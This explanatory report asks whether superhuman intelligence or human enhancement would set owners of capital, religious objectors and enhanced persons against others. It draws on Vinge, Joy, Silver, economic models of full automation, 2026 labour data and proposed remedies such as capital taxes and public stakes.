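# Would Superhuman Intelligence Bring Social Conflict? Wealth, Religion and the Law of Enhanced Persons

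## What is the prediction of social crisis, and where did it come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which superhuman intelligence makes change so fast or so deep that earlier forecasts no longer hold. Most writing on it is about whether it will happen, when, and whether humans would survive. Fewer writers discuss who would get rich along the way, who would object, and how the law would treat people whose abilities far exceed everyone else's. Some of these writers expect a crisis that sets rich against poor, religious against secular, and people with enhanced abilities against people without them. They also complain that optimists leave this out. This report calls the optimists' version a smooth-transition account, meaning a forecast in which society adapts to superhuman intelligence without a major political or social crisis.

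### Superhuman machines and enhanced people

I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human minds far behind. He was hopeful, and opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. His main condition was that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Later writers replaced Good's term with "superintelligence", meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every field.

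The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea its popular name, the singularity, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The word came from John von Neumann, though Vinge suspected that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the idea. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

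Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the brain directly. He distinguished artificial intelligence from the approaches that build on humans, which he called Intelligence Amplification.

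That division has lasted. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) concluded that careful accounts of the singularity all involve an acceleration, a discontinuity and a superintelligence, but describe two very different futures. In one, machines overtake people; in the other, people merge with their technology and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Writers mostly treat the first as a threat and the second as a triumph.

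The second future is the one transhumanists hope for. They believe that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits. They would do this through enhancement, which is a change to body or mind meant to raise ability rather than cure disease. Giving growth hormone to a healthy child whose parents want extra height is enhancement, while giving it to a child whose body fails to make it is treatment. An enhanced person is someone whose abilities have been raised through enhancement.

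The nature of the social conflict depends a good deal on whether superhuman intelligence comes from machines or from enhancing people. A superhuman machine is, at least to begin with, property. If machines do most of the work that people now earn wages for, the income goes to their owners, so the conflict is over who owns the machines. An enhancement can't be owned by anyone except the person who has it, so the conflict is over who receives one. That depends on who can pay, whom the state permits, and what parents chose before a child was born. The remedies differ as well. A government can tax the income from machines and hand the money out, but it can't redistribute a better memory, only pay for more people to have one.

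Treating machines as a threat and human enhancement as a triumph seems too simple. Vinge had hoped that amplifying humans would be safer than building machines, but he gave up that hope. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might well be kinder than an amplified human one.

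### The three predicted conflicts

One predicted conflict is over wealth. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite and finally bringing the technological unemployment that people had long predicted. In another version, parents with money buy enhanced abilities for their children, who grow up to earn more and buy more for their own children. The biologist Lee Silver had pictured this eventually producing a society of genetic classes. The two versions could also reinforce each other, since the owners of the machines would be the people best able to pay for enhancement.

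A religious conflict, unlike one over wealth, would be about whether anyone should have the technology at all. Someone who believes that God made humans in his own image, or that God's plan limits what people may alter, may think people have no right to enhance themselves. In *Transhumanism and Society*, a study of the dispute over enhancement, the sociologist Lilley (2013) found this way of thinking among ordinary undergraduates, who judged biotechnology by their understanding of God's plan. Sharing the benefits more fairly would not answer this objection, because the objection is to enhancement itself.

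The third conflict is legal and moral, and concerns the equality of citizens. Lilley takes the argument from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It holds that democracy works because voters assume that other voters have much the same capacities as they do. Children and chimpanzees have no vote, in part because people think they reason less well. If enhanced people came to differ sharply from everyone else in thought or feeling, voters could no longer assume they were alike, and the political community would split. An enhanced majority might then deny the unenhanced the vote for reasoning less well, or a frightened unenhanced majority might refuse the enhanced their rights. But adults already differ widely in intelligence and still vote as equals, so the argument applies only if enhancement creates a much larger gap than any that now exists among adults.

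### Joy, Fukuyama and Garreau

Bill Joy brought these worries to a wide readership. He was the cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book about humans merging with robots. Joy (2000) writes in *Why the future doesn't need us* that the passage that troubled him most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

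Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people can. People might then let the machines make the decisions, in which case humanity's fate depends on them. Otherwise, some people keep control, and the large systems are run by "a tiny elite". Unlike earlier elites, this one would not need other people's labour, so the mass of people would become a burden to it. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a gentler one might persuade them to have fewer children. A kind one would look after them and give them hobbies, a life Kaczynski compares to that of domestic animals.

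Joy found an economic version in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would drive prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. But markets are never completely free, and in the same passage Moravec suggested the best-known remedy for this conflict over wealth, which is for governments to tax the robots' output. He thought this could keep humans in high style, perhaps for a long while.

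Joy was alarmed mainly by self-replication, not class conflict; the idea of the tiny elite was Kaczynski's. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines can copy themselves, as a bomb cannot, and building them would take knowledge rather than rare materials or large plants. Joy feared that individuals or small groups could use them to cause mass destruction. He proposed giving up research on self-replicating technologies. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight. Joy had already heard a calmer answer over dinner from his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is a smooth-transition account, but Hillis did not explain how people would adapt.

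Writing in 2002, Francis Fukuyama, the political theorist famous for declaring the "end of history", feared two political consequences of enhancement, by Lilley's account. If parents could engineer their children, the most powerful families would extend their advantages and perfect an aristocracy. And if someone could alter human nature to make citizens more docile, an authoritarian government would face a population incapable of dissent. Fukuyama regarded liberal democracy as a crowning achievement, and he worried about these technologies more than about terrorism or religious fundamentalism because he thought free government depends on the kind of creature that lives under it. But rich parents acting freely would produce the aristocracy, while docile citizens would suit a state or ruling group that wanted obedience, so a law that guards against one danger may do little about the other.

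The journalist Joel Garreau covered both the optimists and the pessimists in *Radical Evolution* (2005), for which he interviewed Kurzweil, Joy and people at DARPA, the American military's research agency. He contrasted a "Heaven" scenario, in which disease and inequality are gone, with a "Hell" scenario, in which the same technologies bring humanity to the edge of extinction. He also expected people to divide into three groups. The Enhanced would adopt the new technologies, the Naturals would have access but refuse, perhaps on moral grounds, and the Rest would have no access. A dispute over wealth concerns only the Rest, since the Naturals go without by choice. Subsidies might win over the Rest, but they wouldn't change the Naturals' minds. Unlike the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, none of the three writers made open war the centre of the forecast.

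### The transhumanists and their opponents

By then the argument had organised camps. One was the World Transhumanist Association, later renamed Humanity+. It wanted technologies that would let everyone be "better than well", and in its declaration it looked forward to overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings and involuntary suffering. Kurzweil was the best-known promoter of its cause. James Hughes, a leading figure in the association, supplied much of the political theory. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, he argued that if people have a right to control their own bodies, that right should include augmenting them, and that whatever kinds of persons result should be able to vote.

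Lilley calls the other side conservationists because each member of this unlikely group wanted to conserve something. Religious conservatives wanted to protect the idea that humans are made in the image of God. The environmentalist Bill McKibben admired people's natural endowments and did not want artificial ones to compromise them. Habermas and Fukuyama wanted to keep the liberal state.

Conservative and liberal critics of enhancement could work together because they wanted the same ban, though for nearly opposite reasons. The conservatives already distrusted modern life and thought enhancement would give people more of it. Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics in the United States, saw consumer society drifting towards Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, with companies selling people every indulgence and making them dependent. The liberals rather liked the modern world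 and feared that enhancement would undo two or three centuries of progress towards equality. Such a coalition can agree to oppose a technology, but it would have much more trouble agreeing on how to regulate one that already existed.

The transhumanists answered that the villain in Huxley's novel is the state. They argued that free citizens will turn down technologies that reduce their freedom, as long as individual rights are protected and there are limits on what governments can dictate. Gregory Stock, another advocate of enhancement, added that parents look after their children better than anyone else does, and that applications people find dangerous or repulsive will fail in the market.

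This is a decent answer to the fear of totalitarianism, but a much weaker one to McKibben, who expected competition for school places and good jobs to push reluctant parents into enhancing their children. Nobody would coerce these parents, but they may buy a product they find repulsive because the family next door has bought it. Hughes made genetic choices sound ordinary by comparing them to the food and schooling that parents already provide, but rich and poor children do not get the same food and schooling either. The deepest disagreement between the camps is probably whether free choice would prevent the division or cause it. Arguments about rights do not settle this, because the answer depends largely on what enhancements cost, how well they work, and how much of an advantage each one gives over other people.

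All of these predictions warrant some caution. Lilley treats the whole debate as a call to arms, in which both camps were trying to recruit supporters and change policy. Frightening and rosy forecasts are both useful for that.

### How near it now seems

For most of this history, superhuman intelligence was decades off. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI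 itself. Later that month, Patel (2026) brought together one of the update's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, and a more sceptical researcher, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Erdil doubted that software could keep speeding up its own improvement for long enough without more computing power. His median date for full automation was 2040, ten years past the end of Vinge's window. The two agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needed a workable plan in either case. Both forecasts are about machines rather than enhanced people, so if either is roughly right, the quarrel over ownership is likely to come first.

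## Would superhuman machines divide the owners of capital from everyone else?

People have built labour-saving machines since the Industrial Revolution, and wages have risen enormously over that time. Anyone who predicts that superhuman machines will enrich their owners and leave everyone else behind has to explain why this pattern would break. There is a decent explanation, but it holds only if machines can do practically everything.

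### Why machines have raised wages so far

Economists split a country's income into the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. Capital here means everything productive apart from labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre.

In a bakery with two bakers, a second oven helps a great deal, a third helps a little, and a tenth stands idle because nobody has time to use it. As owners buy more ovens, each oven earns less. The bakers become more valuable because ovens are useless without them and rival bakeries will pay to hire them. Accumulating capital therefore raises wages and lowers the owners' rate of return.

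The owners' share of income also falls if that return drops fast enough. If doubling the number of ovens cuts the earnings of each by more than half, the owners end up with less in total. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when a growing supply of capital lowers its share of income, and gross substitutes when it raises that share.

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn better returns. This widens the income gap indefinitely only if capital and labour are gross substitutes, and most economists think they have been complements. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, collects the evidence against Piketty's account of the past. It notes that the capital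 share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, despite a vast build-up of capital. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors also mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. However, the capital share in American business outside farming has recently reached 44%, although the share for the whole economy is lower and flatter.

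Suppose a bakery's ovens run themselves. An owner who buys another oven can produce another bakery's worth of bread without hiring anyone. If machines are perfect replacements for people, adding capital doesn't raise wages. If they are good but imperfect replacements, wages can still rise, but the owners' income rises faster. Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty, though wrong about the past, will probably be right about the future.

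### A formula for both cases

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put the old world and the new one into a single production function, which is a formula for how much an economy makes from given inputs. By transformative AI they mean AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. Their example has two layers:

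$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha) S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0$$

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\, AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

$Y$ is total output. $K$ is physical capital, including computer chips, robots, buildings and ordinary equipment. $S$ is cognitive input, all the thinking that directs the equipment, and it combines human cognitive work, $H$, with the work of AI software, $AI$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much each input counts. The exponents $\theta$ and $\omega$ set how easily one input can replace another. A negative exponent makes two inputs complements, and an exponent between 0 and 1 makes them substitutes, with 1 meaning perfect substitutes.

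If pay follows contribution, the human share of the income from cognitive work is

$$\frac{\beta H^{\omega}}{\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\, AI^{\omega}}$$

Let $\beta$ be 0.5, and suppose there is one unit of human work and 100 units of AI. With $\omega = -1$, the human term is 0.5 and the AI term is 0.5 divided by 100, or 0.005. People get 0.5/0.505, about 99% of the income. With $\omega = 0.5$, the human term is still 0.5, but the AI term is 0.5 times the square root of 100, or 5. People get 0.5/5.5, about 9%. The two cases have the same amount of AI and differ only in whether it can work without people.

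A smaller share does not have to mean a smaller income, though. With $\omega = -1$, raising AI from one unit to 100 lifts total cognitive input only from 1 to 1.98, because people remain the bottleneck. With $\omega = 0.5$ it rises to about 30, and workers' 9% share of 30 is more than their 99% share of 1.98. These figures are not a forecast of wages, since thinking would get cheaper as it became plentiful. Trammell and Patel later added a note to their essay saying that wages might even be very high under full automation.

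In the top layer of the formula, $\theta$ is negative, which means that thinking is of little use without equipment to direct. Once AI software is abundant, chips and robots become the bottleneck, and Growiec and colleagues conclude that the owners of this hardware eventually collect nearly all income. The software's owners might do very well for a while, but their share would then shrink towards zero if software kept outgrowing hardware. Elsewhere the three economists assume that capital and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case the formula would give the software's owners a steady share.

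This result depends on AI being able to do every essential task. If even some of those tasks still need people, workers move into them, where their labour is scarce and highly paid. In the model, labour then gets back all the income that doesn't go to physical capital, however capable AI becomes at the other tasks.

Partial automation could also be divisive. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people still build the AI. The wages of workers whom AI can replace, such as customer-service staff and routine coders, fall even while total output grows. Pay keeps pace with the economy for doctors, teachers and others who use AI without competing against it, and rises faster for the engineers and researchers who build it. The first conflict over the gains from AI might therefore be between employees whose pay falls and those whose pay rises,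 rather than between employees and the owners of capital.

### From unequal wealth to unequal incomes

Trammell and Patel use today's distribution of wealth to estimate how unequal incomes would be under full automation. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth (corrected from 0.83). If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of capital, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Roughly a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, so they would have no income without help.

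People hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, usually their own home, and a cheap house contributes nothing to a robot factory. Company shares would gain much more value, and the richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded stock, while the bottom half hold 1%. Trammell and Patel think an income Gini of 0.95 is plausible on these grounds alone.

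If machines replaced human labour, the wealth gap would widen, because some people save more than others and some get better returns. A fortune growing at 7% a year doubles relative to one growing at 5% in about 37 years. In the past, accumulating capital eventually lowered returns and raised wages, which limited the gap. That would no longer happen if production didn't need human workers.

Part of the advantage in returns comes from private markets. Young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own a piece. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of ideas and secret technology, which small investors can't easily value. Founding companies still makes some new families rich, but Trammell and Patel expect that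 to end once AI systems do the founding, since the systems would themselves have owners.

Inheritance would also matter far more. Somebody who squanders an inheritance today can get a job, but in a fully automated economy neither they nor their children would have any way to recover financially.

The outlook for poor countries is worse still. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods can quickly make their many workers more productive. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021), argue that this stops when capital can replace labour. To a first approximation, countries would then keep their relative positions, with income per person in proportion to the capital per person they started with. Oil has brought data centres to the Gulf states, but natural resources account for only about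 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. Poor Americans could at least vote to tax the owners of data centres in Virginia, but poor Malawians, who have no vote there, would depend on the generosity of foreign governments.

### Would labour really become worthless?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share could rise a long way but disputes that it would therefore reach 100%. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must accumulate faster than labour forever. People only keep saving while the return covers their impatience, perhaps 3–5% a year, plus the value their machines lose. Fast progress makes machines lose value quickly, because next year's chip makes this year's obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value a year, capital has to earn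 about 33% indefinitely, however much has already accumulated. If the return falls below this, accumulation stops and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

The obsolescence argument is probably weaker than it looks. A chip that loses value because a better one is available still computes as much as it did before, and the next dollar of savings buys more computing than the last. So the stock of useful machines could keep growing even while individual machines lose value fast. Albrecht gives good reasons to doubt the endpoint, but a capital share of 80% would already be about twice the top of its historical range, and a rise that large would surely be enough to start a political fight.

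Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that labour would lose its value. Agriculture employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, and in between people invented jobs that no farmer could have imagined. The analogy is flawed because those farmhands moved into work that machines couldn't do, while the prediction he disputes is about a world with no such work left. Thompson's better argument is that people want other people, and will prefer human lovers, podcasters and artists because they are human, however good the robots get.

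In terms of the formula, this means that human work stays essential in some tasks, in which case labour's share recovers. Trammell and Patel would reply that machines only have to come close enough to people, in customers' eyes, that customers don't shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods get cheap. Nobody knows whether customers would make that shift. People will probably pay to watch human athletes, but they seem less likely to spend most of their income on it.

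Thompson also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone had everything they wanted. His partial answer is that people judge their lives by comparison with others, and he thinks social media has made many feel poorer by showing them private jets. If so, universal comfort might not stop people from resenting the robots' owners.

### Would ownership survive?

All of this assumes that property law will not change. Thompson finds it odd to imagine machines that can do anything, yet remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, and calls this basic math, but lists several premises they leave unstated: humans must survive, remain the main holders of capital, and make sensible decisions while surrounded by far superior minds, and everyone must respect property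 claims of unlimited size. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared relying on legal title against a superintelligence to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea.

Even if property law survived, AI systems might end up with the property. They would be making most of the transactions, so allowing them to own things would be convenient, and they would invest better than anyone else. Growiec and colleagues analyze a version of this in which AI systems accumulate their own hardware alongside people. Inequality among humans might then fall again, because rich and poor alike would live in a small, stagnant economy next to a booming one that none of them owned.

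These objections are strong reasons to doubt that the heirs of today's billionaires will own nearly everything, but much weaker reasons to doubt that there will be conflict. If a democracy decides that nobody may own a trillion robots, the owners will presumably resist. If the machines take the property for themselves, both rich and poor will lose. Property law could change peacefully, as it has before, but even if it has to change, that is little reason to expect a smooth transition.

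### What Anthropic's listing changes

Trammell and Patel complained that ordinary savers couldn't buy into the leading AI companies. Less than a year later, on 19 November 2026, they could buy shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It was the largest initial public offering on record, and British savers could buy at the same price through their own retail offer.

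The listing does show that private markets are not permanently closed. Trammell and Patel argued that going public would lose its appeal in a very unequal world because a few rich people would hold nearly all the money worth raising. In 2026, building AI cost so much that the public's money was still worth raising.

However, the timing supports them. Anthropic was already worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so the gains up to that point had gone to earlier owners. Marketplace's *Who will score big from Anthropic's IPO?* (2026) lists these as the founders, early staff, venture capital firms and foreign governments' wealth funds. Ordinary people indirectly own some of that money, because venture firms invest for pension funds and anyone can buy shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which together owned more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock. But 42% of Americans held no stocks at all as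 of 2022, so indirect ownership does not benefit them.

The sale was also small, covering 980 million shares at $83 each, or a little over 5% of the company. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell below $83 within days, so small investors who bought at the opening lost more than a quarter of their money, at least for a while. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* reports that insiders other than the founders could sell about 315 million shares from the first day, and that the allocation reportedly favoured existing investors. A share with a weak vote is still worth owning for someone worried about income, but new shareholders got little say over the company, so the listing did very little to address the worry that a small group would control superhuman machines.

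### What the job market showed in late 2026

American unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, which suggests that machines were not yet pushing people out of work on a large scale. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and that hourly wages were up just 3% on the year before, the smallest gain in almost six years. Unemployment fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. With baby boomers retiring and the government restricting immigration, the economy may need few or no new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. Still, there was little sign of mass dismissal, as new claims for unemployment benefits had just hit their lowest level in over 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls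 to 4%*, and there were slightly more vacancies than unemployed people. Young Americans, however, were finding it extremely hard to get hired.

The most widely repeated numbers on AI and jobs came from the bank Goldman Sachs. It counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that construction linked to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. The two figures can't be subtracted to find AI's net effect on jobs because, as IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) explains, they cover different periods and different things. The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill, and the construction jobs are temporary.

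Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable too. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The 97% drop from May to October does not reflect a similar drop in AI's ability to replace people. One large company's announcement can swing a monthly total, and so can fashions in how managers explain layoffs to investors.

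The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Among firms that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that don't, and 39% had added staff. Only 9% of the AI users that made cuts said AI played a major part. Where AI did play some part, far more employers said that inexperienced workers suffered most than said the opposite.

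Goldman's own estimate of the overall effect is a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). AI replaces 25,000 jobs and adds 9,000 by making workers more useful. The American economy was gaining about 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, so the loss is noticeable but modest. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected net losses of less than 2–4% over five years. Goldman predicted that AI would displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, though many of them would find other jobs. The bank also thinks the worst losses may be concentrated in a short period. Companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), but 2026 brought a boom in AI investment instead.

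This is fairly good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the end of 2026. It is poor evidence about full automation, because the economy would look much the same at this stage whether machines complement workers or just aren't good enough yet to replace them. Unemployment may even be the wrong thing to watch. In Jackson and Kanik's model, workers replaced by AI move to other tasks and accept lower pay, so the unemployment rate could stay at 4% while the division between capital owners and everyone else grew. Better warning signs would be falling pay in the occupations that AI does well and a continuing rise in capital's share of income. November's weak wage growth is consistent with that model, but a single month's figure could have several other explanations.

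### What each remedy needs

Much of the disagreement over remedies comes from people wanting different things. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would be enough to prevent poverty, since an economy run by superhuman machines would be so rich. A tax that small would not stop a few people from owning everything. The tax needed also depends on the aim in Jackson and Kanik's model, where the government taxes the people who build AI to compensate the workers it replaces. The tax rate has to keep rising to prevent those workers' share of the economy from shrinking, but if the aim is only to keep them as well off as they were before AI, the rate rises at first and later falls because the economy outgrows the cost.

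A universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, is well suited to preventing poverty. Trials have generally found that it does little to discourage work, although no country has made one permanent. Funding is its weak point, because taxes on wages would run short just as people came to need the payment. The money therefore has to come from capital, and the payment has to grow with capital income or it will become trivial in a fast-growing economy. The owners of capital would have a strong incentive to lobby for slower increases.

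Sharing out the capital itself avoids that annual fight. Under what economists call universal basic capital, each person holds a stake in the country's companies or in a fund that owns them, and the income grows automatically as the capital does. Growiec and colleagues prefer this to the other remedies they survey because it changes who owns the capital, not just who receives the income. It works only if people can't sell their stakes. Otherwise, people short of cash would sell to richer people, and ownership would concentrate again.

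A tenth of Anthropic at its offer price would be worth $150 billion, or around $440 for each American. That is the total value of the stake, not a yearly income, so nobody could live on it. Shared ownership makes sense as a bet that AI companies will become many times larger, and a government that wants to profit from that growth has to acquire its stake beforehand.

Moravec suggested taxing the robots, but robots can be built somewhere else. Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital, and admit that it would need something close to worldwide agreement. They show why full automation makes this harder. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after about a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. A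 country that refused to join the agreement might quickly outgrow the ones trying to punish it. The AI Futures Project has proposed selling a limited number of permits to build chips and robots, and paying the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to avoid because they would have to pay before building anything, but it would also need international agreement and close inspection.

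Albrecht raises a problem with taxing capital that worldwide agreement wouldn't fix. Savers who dislike the tax can save less, so fewer machines get built. As long as machines still make workers more productive, having fewer of them lowers wages. On this view, workers bear part of a tax that was supposed to help them. The objection is serious for the next decade or so, but much weaker in a world where hardly anyone lives on wages. It also leaves out how the revenue is spent. As Mowshowitz points out, workers who lose a little pay and receive a large transfer can still be better off.

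In 2026 several American politicians and executives proposed taxing AI use instead, often by the token, the small chunk of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Growiec and colleagues think such a tax might help at first but then lose its effect, because in their model the money ends up with the owners of hardware. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) gives a different reason for doubt. In its simulation, the lasting profit is a licence fee paid to whoever owns the AI model. If the owner is at home, as in the United States, a wealth tax reaches this profit well and cuts the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income leaves the Gini almost unchanged. If the owner is abroad, as it mostly would be for Britain, the fee leaves the country, and taxes on robots, computing or tokens largely miss it. Britain would have to tax the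 revenue that AI companies earn from British customers, or the fee as it crosses the border. The exact numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but it seems right that a country that imports its AI can't copy the tax policy of one that exports it.

Each of these remedies also needs a government that ordinary people can still influence. Trammell and Patel are fairly hopeful. They think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because there will be no need to reward hard work and because voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But democracy may not last if it spread because industry needed workers, who could organise and strike. Trammell and Patel answer that people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, even if nobody needs their labour. Mowshowitz, following the researcher Jan Kulveit, expects this to fail because machines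 would take over policing and fighting too.

If workers' bargaining power is going to fade, they would do best to settle the question of ownership while employers still need them. But that is also when Albrecht's objection is strongest and a heavy tax on capital would hurt wages most. Buying a public stake in AI companies early and letting it grow looks like the least bad solution. The public would still have made an ordinary investment if AI turned out to be like other technologies.

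## Would enhancement create a hereditary upper class?

If rich parents could buy genetic changes that made their children more intelligent, and the children passed these on, the family might keep its position for generations, because a tax that took its shares would leave the genes in place.

### Silver's forecast

The best-known version of this idea comes from Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, in *Remaking Eden* (1997). Silver imagines the United States in 2350. About a tenth of Americans are "GenRich", short for gene-enriched, and carry synthetic genes that their families have collected over many generations. They control the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. Everyone else is a "Natural" and works as a labourer or in a low-paid service job. Silver's Naturals descend from people who couldn't pay for enhancement, unlike Garreau's, who refuse it. *The biotechnology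 culture clash* (2006), by GM Watch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, describes the GenRich as "a genetic aristocracy". Silver, who wasn't campaigning against the technologies, thought parents would want them, companies would sell them, and governments would struggle to stop either.

Silver forecasts that rich families will buy genetic advantages, pass them on, and use the extra earnings to buy more. In this forecast, their children also marry one another, partly because the parents don't want them to dilute an expensive investment. After enough generations, enhanced and unenhanced people can no longer have children together, and Silver treats them as separate species.

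The rich would presumably buy enhancements first, but the claim that this would create a hereditary upper class needs evidence that the enhancements work well enough to matter and that other people would still be unable to buy them a generation later.

A parent passes on only half of his or her genes, so a genetic advantage shrinks with each generation unless the enhanced marry each other. Suppose someone has ten extra IQ points thanks to genes that their parents selected. A child with an unselected partner would inherit about five of those points on average, and a grandchild two or three. People already tend to marry partners with similar schooling, but Silver's forecast requires the enhanced to choose partners from their own group far more strictly, for centuries, in a country where the Naturals outnumber the GenRich nine to one.

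Separation into species is the least plausible part of Silver's prediction. Choosing among a couple's embryos only picks a child they might have conceived anyway, so the descendants of selected children could have children with anybody. A biological barrier to interbreeding would take a much more drastic change, such as extra chromosomes. But aristocracies have lasted without being separate species, so Silver could still be right about the upper class even if he is wrong about species.

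### Would the price fall?

Kurzweil replies in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the rich get a head start only with versions that don't work well. A new technology is expensive and works poorly at first, then works a little better while still expensive, and eventually becomes cheap and works well. One of his examples is AIDS drugs, which went from tens of thousands of dollars a year to a few hundred in poor countries and became much more effective. On this view, by the time an enhancement works well enough to create a hereditary upper class, nearly everyone can afford it.

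Madsen Pirie makes the same argument in *The implications of designer babies*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. The first human genome cost billions to sequence, and sequencing one now costs less than a weekend in Paris. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb, became mainstream within a generation. Pirie thinks a ban would increase inequality more than the price does, because only people who could afford to travel abroad would get round it.

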